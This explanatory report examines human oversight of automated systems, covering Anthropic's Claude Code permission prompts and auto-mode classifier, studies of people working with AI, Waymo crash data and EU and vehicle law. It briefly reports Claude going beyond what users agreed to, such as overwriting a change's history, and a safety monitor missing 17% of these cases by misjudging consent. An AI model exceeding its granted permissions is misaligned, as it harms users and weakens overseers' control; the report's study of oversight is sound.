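Anthropic's study of agent autonomy followed users of Claude Code, its coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved its every action in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

The most experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

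That is plausible, but experienced users may instead attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who found the agent unreliable may also have left before reaching 750 sessions. An interruption also does not always mean that the user caught something dangerous. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

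Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions can prevent mistakes that no permission prompt would catch, such as misreading a vague request. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

The study covers only one company's models. For software that other companies built on those models, Anthropic could examine single actions but not whole tasks, and it could not see whether a person checked the result later. Claude judged whether a human was involved and sometimes found involvement where there was none, so the reported figure of 73% of those actions having some human in the loop is an upper limit. Most importantly, the data don't show how many harmful actions users missed.

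### Why Anthropic reduced the prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presented.

People can approve most requests and still be paying attention. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97%. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, without seeing any danger in it. Anthropic therefore needed a test in which it knew the right answer.

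In one study, 1,053 paid testers did a coding exercise in which a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

In that mode, Claude can read files and edit the current project without review. A separate AI model checks riskier actions, such as running commands or using the web. A fast first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check determines whether to block it. If an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude goes back to asking for approval.

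Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions had been starting with permission checks switched off, which suggested that many users had already given up on prompts, and for them an automatic check is better than none.

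The comparison with attentive users is less certain. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would not have affected them, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the automatic check missed 17%. In most of the missed cases, it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

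Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of automatic ones. Users mostly chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What independent studies found

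Better prompts can help people catch unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, in one of four prompt designs. With a short, conventional prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When the prompt also showed the exact action, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps, people approved 32.5%. With a version that connected these facts in a statement of the consequence, they approved 24%.

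The last improvement might be due to chance, since the uncertainty range included zero effect. The fullest prompt took a median of 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the short one, and people approved slightly fewer safe requests. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had far more reason to be suspicious than an ordinary user would.

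Letting people write their own rules seems less promising. Yan had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who were asked to approve or reject every action stopped 60% of these seven. In a second group, a model reviewed actions first and passed doubtful ones to the participant, and 54% of the seven were stopped.

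The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data, and stopped only 40% of the unrequested actions. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. When the assistant later asked, they usually agreed, so they had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

The third group stopped the fewest unrequested actions even though it saw about 11 prompts on average and the first group saw 18, which is some evidence against the idea that fewer prompts sharpen attention. But 18 prompts in a session of about 11 minutes are probably too few to tire anyone. Yan also recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment. Some of the unrequested actions were acceptable to most participants, since 88% of the first group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. All three groups reported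 a similar, high sense of control, even though the third stopped fewer unrequested actions.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and should not count as a lasting preference. A chatbot that offers "always allow" after ten quick approvals could turn a tired user's habit into a permanent rule. They also recommend showing more clearly which actions users can undo, and letting users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach.

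### Asking about ten actions instead of a hundred

Fewer prompts can be safer. Suppose a chatbot takes 100 actions a day, one of them harmful. The chance of stopping the harm is the chance that the chatbot asks about that action multiplied by the chance that the user then notices the problem.

- Ask about all 100, with a user who notices harm 20% of the time: 1 × 0.2 = 20%
- Ask about the 10 riskiest, which include the harmful action 80% of the time, with a user who notices 70% of the time: 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%

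The shorter list stops the harm on 56% of days, even though it leaves out the harmful action on 20%. On the other 24%, the user sees the action and approves it.

All of this gain comes from the user noticing more often. If the user still noticed only 20% of the time, the shorter list would stop the harm on 16% of days, which is worse than asking about everything. The shorter list is better only if the user notices more than 25% of the time.

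Real users might not reach 70%. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in a session, so cutting the number of prompts may not be enough. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study caught 76% with the fullest prompt, but they were expecting trouble. A short list with prompts that explain the consequence is the most promising combination and would also save time. At the median times in Hossain and colleagues' study, answering 100 short prompts takes about 27 minutes, while answering ten of the fullest takes under six.

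### Who writes the rules?

In the example, whoever picks the ten riskiest actions has in effect approved the other 90, much as the retailer's manager approved small refunds.

Anthropic writes the fixed instructions for how Claude Code's automatic mode judges an action and what counts as the user's consent. Users can adjust which systems the mode trusts, what it blocks and which exceptions it allows. In ChatGPT workspaces run by an employer, the employer can restrict what staff may approve, and OpenAI does not offer staff a lasting "always allow" option for connected apps.

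There are good reasons to move some authority this way. Specialists can carefully consider a rule against publishing passwords once, and the software can then apply it consistently all day. But an error in the rule affects every user, just as an error in Waymo's instructions affects its whole fleet. A user who never sees a prompt is also less likely to notice that the rule doesn't suit her, for example if the chatbot's maker saw no value in tax receipts that she needs.

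Yan's participants mostly chose not to decide in advance, even when the choice was simple. Many users will probably keep whatever rules the maker supplies, so the choice of default is important. For tracing, someone at the company must then understand what the rules allow and answer for the results. A readable record of what the software approved without asking would help users challenge those rules, especially if they received it while they could still undo the action.

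## Does adding a human check improve decisions?

A human check makes decisions more accurate only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. Experiments suggest that people often don't do this when the machine is more accurate than they are. Most other reasons to involve a person, such as hearing an appeal, don't require that person to approve the decision in advance.

### How a check can add errors

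Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1% of them wrong. A reviewer checks every decision, corrects 60% of the errors and overrides 2% of the right decisions.

- Errors the system makes: 1% of 10,000, or 100
- Errors the reviewer corrects: 60% of 100, or 60
- Errors the reviewer introduces: 2% of 9,900, or 198
- Errors at the end: 100 − 60 + 198 = 238

The error rate rises from 1% to about 2.4%, even though the reviewer catches most errors and leaves 98% of the right answers alone. Right answers outnumber errors by 99 to 1, so wrongly overriding 2% of them adds more errors than the reviewer corrects.

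Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of right answers the reviewer wrongly overrides. The check reduces errors when

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*, or equivalently *e* > *w* ÷ (*c* + *w*).

For this reviewer, the threshold is 0.02 ÷ 0.62, or about 3.2%. If the system were wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer would cut the error rate to 5.8%. A check that was useful when a company introduced it can therefore become harmful as the system improves, even if the reviewer works as before.

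This count weights all errors equally. The reviewer introduces 3.3 errors for each one corrected, so leaving aside the reviewer's pay, the check is still worthwhile if the errors it removes are, on average, more than 3.3 times as harmful as those it adds. That can easily be true, as with the school bus in Austin, where waiting unnecessarily would have delayed the car by a minute.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

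Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, lowers the share of errors that a reviewer corrects. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. The gauges were always accurate, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it were more likely to miss the event than students without an aid. Some also followed the aid's advice when the gauges contradicted it.

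Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased suggestions sharply reduced the benefit.

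Distrust, by contrast, leads reviewers to override more right answers. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the model make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. They later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Limiting the size of adjustments might therefore keep reviewers involved while reducing the damage they can do.

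People do not always distrust machines, though. In experiments that Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019, people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Accuracy depends on whether a reviewer trusts the machine more when it is right. An approval rate does not measure this, so an organisation has to test reviewers on cases where it already knows the right answer, as Anthropic did with permission prompts.

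### A hundred experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI did alone and together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most resemble a human check.

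The results are in Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | Effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, for tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
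| Same, for tasks of creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI than on their own, but adding a person did not usually improve on the AI's results. Together they did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better than the person, and better than either alone where the person was better.

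In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so for every 100 reviews they introduced about four more errors than they corrected in the AI's answers. On the birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

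Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no clear difference on average, which is discouraging for designers who hope more information will make weak reviewers good. However, more detailed permission prompts did help in Hossain and colleagues' study.

Results varied greatly between experiments, which the overall average does not show. Comparison with the better of the person or the AI is also a strict test, because a manager may not know beforehand which will do better. The review leaves out tasks that neither could do alone.

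### Newer models, similar results

These losses might have reflected the weaknesses of older AI. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, again found that people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. It covers mostly newer experiments with generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, and shares almost no studies with the earlier review.

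*AutoAnalysis* also links better results to dividing the work so that people and AI each do what they are good at. Vaccaro and colleagues had found only three experiments that assigned separate parts in advance, too few to show whether dividing the work this way helped.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

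*From Tool to Teammate* reports a more structured approach, tested on 70 clinicians in 2025. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%. The gap between 85% and 90% may be due to chance, but the trial found no evidence that the clinicians made the AI more accurate.

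Beginners can gain far more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 trial with 68 students, those with a model diagnosed 77.5% of cases correctly, compared with 32.4% for those without it. This strongly supports giving students the model, but is little evidence on whether a student should check the model's work. The form of the advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, found large differences between formats, but no clear benefit from either a standard answer or a list of possible diagnoses.

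Written cases favour the AI because someone has already examined the patient and decided which facts to include. Newer models have replaced most of the models tested in these trials. If the newer models make fewer errors, reviewers have to be even more careful about overriding them.

### When oversight rules protect bad systems

Requiring a human check that does not work may do harm. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, so the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them.

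Suppose a city wants software to decide which families a social worker should investigate. When critics object that the software makes too many mistakes, the city promises that a social worker will always have the final say, which makes the objection much less persuasive. If the social worker then follows the software almost every time, families get little protection, and the city and the software company can both blame the social worker for the mistakes.

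Green proposes moving from human oversight to institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review that case, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

The demand for evidence is more convincing than the demand for public approval. A retailer has no voters to consult, but it could mix 200 refund claims with known answers into an employee's queue and measure how many errors the employee corrects and introduces. Public approval of every system would be slow, and a committee can approve documents by reflex just as an employee can approve refunds. Green's critique concerns checks that fail, so it does not count against one that an agency has tested and found to work.

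### Waymo's safety record

Driving provides the most data on what happens when no human checks decisions as they are made. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
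|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% (55 fewer crashes) |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% (841 fewer) |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% (357 fewer) |

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on similar roads in those areas, excluding freeways, so it includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the figure for human drivers' injury crashes, on the basis that drivers do not report 32% of them to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

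Waymo did this analysis itself, although its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals and outsiders can download the data. A separate study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, addressed the objection that Waymo's cars are simply newer by comparing them with vehicles from 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims.

The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68% lower than human drivers', and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. In Austin, Waymo's crash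 rate was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes.

The choice of benchmark makes a large difference. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27 because they cover the whole urban area and do not add unreported crashes. Waymo's rate there is 0.67, about half of even the lower benchmark.

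Teoh and colleagues also point out that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes they studied were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Jang (2026) estimates in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often crashes of driverless and human-driven cars injure someone. Empty cars don't explain Waymo's 82% reduction in crashes that set off an airbag, since airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

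A harder problem is that companies write the crash reports. Jang had a language model classify crashes from the companies' descriptions. In 26 cases, data on where the vehicles touched indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Teoh and colleagues read the reports themselves, but they too depended on the companies' descriptions.

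### Would requiring a human driver cost lives?

Waymo's figures imply that average human drivers covering the same 271.3 million miles as its cars would have had 841 more injury crashes and 55 more that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo also cites modelling by RAND, a research institute, in which introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety officials, complains that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting deaths caused by human drivers.

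The argument against requiring people to do the driving is strong. Requiring someone to sit in the car and supervise is different, because the car would still drive itself and the supervisor might correct some of its mistakes. Waymo publishes its mileage only for driverless operation, so nobody outside the company can calculate whether a supervisor makes its cars safer. The Tempe crash gives reason to doubt that supervisors would help much, and paying one for every car would make rides more expensive, so people would make more journeys in cars driven by humans.

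Robotaxis could also add traffic, including miles they drive empty. At Waymo's published crash rates, they reduce injury crashes overall if more than about 18% of their miles replace human driving (0.67 ÷ 3.77). That seems likely, but Waymo's crash data cannot confirm it.

There is also too little data to tell how often Waymo's cars kill people. Teoh and colleagues' figures imply that human drivers have one fatal crash about every 45 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in the 50 million miles studied, but cars no safer than human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of the same result. Waymo says even its current mileage is too low to test fatal crashes separately.

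Crash rates also leave out failures that cause no crash. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation of hundreds of reported incidents, in which Waymo cars allegedly entered construction zones, obstructed emergency crews and drove into floodwater. In Austin, city leaders said the cars had hindered the response to a mass shooting. Waymo replied that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That may be true, but blocking one ambulance can do more harm than many minor collisions.

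The results apply to Waymo's cars on city streets with almost no snow, so a regulator can't rely on them to approve a rival's cars. Other companies don't publish enough mileage data for anyone to calculate their crash rates. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the federal data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

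### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Even if a chatbot made fewer mistakes about refunds than a retailer's staff, a customer might still want a person who can hear an appeal, make an exception, give reasons and take responsibility for the result. Whether that person has to act before the decision or only afterwards depends on which of these the customer needs.

An appeal works only if the customer knows about the decision and the person hearing the appeal can change it. Appeals can be a more accurate check than reviewing every decision, because people with a valid grievance are more likely to complain. Suppose half of the 100 people whom the system treated wrongly appeal, along with 1% of the other 9,900. The reviewer then sees 149 cases, a third of which are errors. With the same skill as before, the reviewer corrects 30 errors and introduces two. That leaves 72 errors, compared with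 238 when the reviewer checks every decision. However, the 50 wronged people who did not appeal get no help, and hardly anyone appeals against a mistake in their own favour.

If a decision could cause irreversible harm, as with a mistaken police visit, a person has to consider the case before the decision takes effect, because an appeal would come too late.

A person can usually also make exceptions after the software has decided. Exceptions are needed only when the software refuses a request, so a chatbot can grant refunds by itself and offer to refer the customer to a person whenever it refuses one. A customer who missed the refund deadline while in hospital then waits an extra day or two. But if a bank's software is about to freeze an account on the day the rent is due, even a short freeze does harm, so an employee should be able to make an exception before the freeze takes effect.

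Whether a person needs to check a decision so that reasons can be given for it depends on the kind of decision. For a routine refusal, the manager who wrote the rule can explain it, and the records show how it was applied. An employee who approved the refusal by reflex would have nothing to add. But some decisions depend on weighing the facts of one case, such as whether a threat in a chat is serious enough to report. A person should work out the reasons for these decisions before acting, because someone who looks for reasons afterwards may only be justifying what has already happened.

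Tracing requires a responsible person to be in place before the company starts using the system and to answer afterwards for what it does. Accountability does not require a person for each decision. Making an employee approve every case can weaken it, because the manager then has somebody else to blame.

None of these reasons requires a driver in a robotaxi. A pedestrian injured by one cannot reverse the collision by appealing. After the collision, she needs treatment, compensation, an explanation and someone with the power to correct the fault. People still have to decide beforehand where the cars may drive and when to withdraw them.

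Some people believe that humans should make certain decisions no matter how accurate machines become. Campaigners against autonomous weapons say this about killing, and if they are right, a person must decide before the weapon fires. There seems to be little reason to apply the same principle to a €30 refund, but it has more force when a company is deciding whether to send the police to someone's home.

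## What does the law require, and who is liable when control is shared?

Laws on human control mostly require that a person be able to intervene, but few require a check on whether that person would do so correctly or in time. A company may have to pay when its chatbot gives a customer a wrong answer. When a Level 2 car crashes, the driver is usually blamed, although a Florida jury in 2025 held Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash. Several countries have written rules for cars that need no driver, and these rules place more of the liability on owners, insurers and the companies behind the software.

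### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains a detailed general rule on human oversight. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category for uses that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as consolidated in July 2026, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

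- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The developer either builds in the means to do this or specifies what the organisation using the system should put in place. Another article requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, these rules come close to the tracing condition. The untrained shuttle attendant with only a stop button would not be an adequate overseer by this standard.

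But Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A company might try to satisfy the requirement on automation bias with an hour of training, even though experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment often followed wrong suggestions.

The rule is much stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

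Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in certain sensitive areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

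The Omnibus also weakened a duty that covers ordinary chatbots. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. A retailer could therefore comply even if the manager responsible for its chatbot learned very little, and the tracing condition would then not be met.

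### Why it misses most cars and chatbots

Carmakers need type approval, an official certificate that a model meets safety rules, before they can sell it in the EU. The AI Act largely leaves cars to that system. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists the two main vehicle-approval regulations among the product laws, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in that part of the list, Article 14 not among them. Article 14 can influence cars only indirectly, because the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain new vehicle rules.

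Most customer-service chatbots fall outside Article 14 because they aren't used in sensitive areas, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. A chatbot that decides whether an applicant is creditworthy could be high-risk, but one that refunds a kettle is not, even if the kettle was dangerous.

Such a chatbot must still comply with the Act's transparency rules, which apply from 2 August 2026 according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Its developer must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. These rules don't give customers a right to speak to a person.

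### Decisions made solely by a machine

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and it covers automated decisions whether or not the system is classed as high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

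Refusing a €30 refund is probably too minor to qualify, but freezing someone's bank account on the day the rent is due could easily be significant enough.

European data protection authorities have tried to prevent companies from exploiting the word "solely" by having an employee approve each decision by reflex. Their guidance rules out token reviews and requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

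The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had scored a loan applicant whom a bank then refused. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Article 22 can therefore still apply when a person makes the final decision but mostly follows the machine's output. This comes closer than Article 14 to testing whether control is real, because it depends on how much the human contributed to the outcome.

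In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which did not amend the article. Britain has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most significant automated decisions if people can contest them and obtain human intervention. The limits are tighter where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated when there is no "meaningful human involvement".

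### The right to reach a person

A customer whose parcel is lost may never receive a decision important enough for Article 22 to apply. The right to reach a member of staff would be more useful to that customer.

EU rules due to apply from June 2026 cover financial services sold at a distance, such as loans and insurance policies. Someone who uses a chatbot or similar online tool before signing up can ask for a person to explain the contract, and in justified cases can also ask afterwards. Spain's customer-service law of December 2025 goes beyond finance, requiring large companies and providers of essential services to let customers speak to a person on request. It gave companies a year to adapt. A US Senate bill introduced in 2025, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and, on request, transfer them to a person in the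 United States.

These measures directly address companies' incentive to make their staff hard to reach. They do less to ensure that staff can resolve problems, so a customer can reach an agent quickly and still find that the agent cannot change the refund. California's and New York's companion-chatbot laws are weaker still, because they give users no right to reach a person.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

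A company may also have to pay for what its chatbot said, even if no employee was involved. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for flights from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offered reduced fares to bereaved passengers, and its chatbot said that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

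That was wrong, because the airline did not accept claims after travel. The chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt bought tickets at the normal price and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused. It later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt turned down.

The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which settles small claims online. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case in February 2024, said the airline was in effect claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission".

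He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It had failed to take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The link was no defence, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is more reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, and C$812.02 in total with interest and fees.

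The airline was the right party to hold liable, because it could have tested, corrected or switched off the chatbot, while Moffatt had no control over it. The decision makes careless mistakes more expensive but lets the company choose how to prevent them, without requiring an employee to check every reply.

The strength of that incentive depends on how many customers claim. In the earlier handoff example, an error cost the company 100 dollars and the customer 400, and an agent who cost 7 dollars cut the chance of an error by five percentage points. If one wronged customer in 20 recovers the 400 dollars, an error costs the company 120 dollars on average. A handoff then saves the company 6 dollars, which is less than the agent costs, so it will still keep the customer with the chatbot. More than one in ten wronged customers would have to recover their loss before handoffs saved the company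 money, and few people go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars.

The ruling is also of limited use as a precedent, because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts and Air Canada did not supply the contract terms it wanted to rely on. A company that warned customers clearly and proved its terms might do better.

### Who must be able to do what in an automated car

Rules for vehicles are more specific about the person's task. UN Regulation 157, which many European and Asian countries apply, covers Level 3 systems on motorways at up to 130 km/h. The car must monitor whether the driver is available. After a takeover request, it must intensify the warning within four seconds and normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop itself, though it may begin sooner in a severe failure.

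Drivers respond in far less than ten seconds on average, and the regulation accounts for the slowest by requiring the car to stop itself if nobody responds. The regulation therefore relies much less on the driver than the rules for a Level 2 car do.

In January 2026, a UN working party approved the text of broader global rules on automated driving, which also cover driverless cars. The rules require the manufacturer to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and to monitor the system's performance on the road. They do not set a single takeover period for every design.

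| Rules | Person with a role | What the person must be able to do | Who answers if the car drives badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Driver (Level 3) | Resume driving after a takeover request | Left to national law |
| Newer UN rules | Depends on the design | Whatever role the manufacturer's safety case relies on | Left to national law |
| Germany | Technical supervisor (Level 4) | Approve a manoeuvre, switch the system off, contact passengers | The vehicle's keeper, through insurance, even without fault |
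| UK, with a user-in-charge | Person in the driver's seat | Take over when the car asks | The insurer pays victims; the authorised company answers to the regulator |
| UK, without one | Staff of a licensed operator | Oversee the journey and respond to problems | As above; the operator also answers for its own duties |
| California | Remote operator | Communicate with passengers and emergency crews | The manufacturer receives police notices; courts decide on damages |
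| US federal law | Nobody specified | No standard for remote assistants | Mostly state law |

Germany has allowed Level 4 vehicles in approved areas since 2021. Each needs a technical supervisor, who does not have to watch it continuously. When the car cannot continue within its rules, it can propose a manoeuvre, and the supervisor assesses the situation and decides whether to allow it. The supervisor can also switch the system off. Supervisors need a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, which is a more demanding standard than the driving licence at issue in Markey's comparison of seven American companies.

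The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for injuries even if nobody was at fault. When the automated system caused the harm, liability is capped at €10 million per accident, twice the normal limit. Victims can therefore be compensated without proving what went wrong in the software. But the keeper of a single shuttle has little control over its software, so the payment encourages safer design only if the insurer can recover the money from the manufacturer.

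Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates these roles most clearly. The "user-in-charge" is a person who is in position to drive the car but is not driving it. While an authorised system is in control, they are immune from prosecution for how the car drives. They remain responsible for things like insurance and seat belts, and they lose the immunity if they do not take over within the time a takeover request allows. An "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the regulator for how the car drives. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the car.

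The British arrangement avoids making the person in the seat a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for failures they had little control over, at least until the takeover period ends. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

### California and the federal gap

California requires driverless cars to have a communication link with remote staff. Since July 2026, state law has also required a telephone line for emergency services and a device in each car that lets crews at the scene talk to a remote human operator. Emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the fleet must start complying within two minutes. This gives control to people outside the company who know about an emergency, such as a fire or shooting.

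The same law lets a police officer issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Previously, officers had no driver to ticket. The notice gives the state's Department of Motor Vehicles a record on which to act, but it is not a fine. In 2025 the department proposed to regulate remote drivers and remote assistants as separate jobs.

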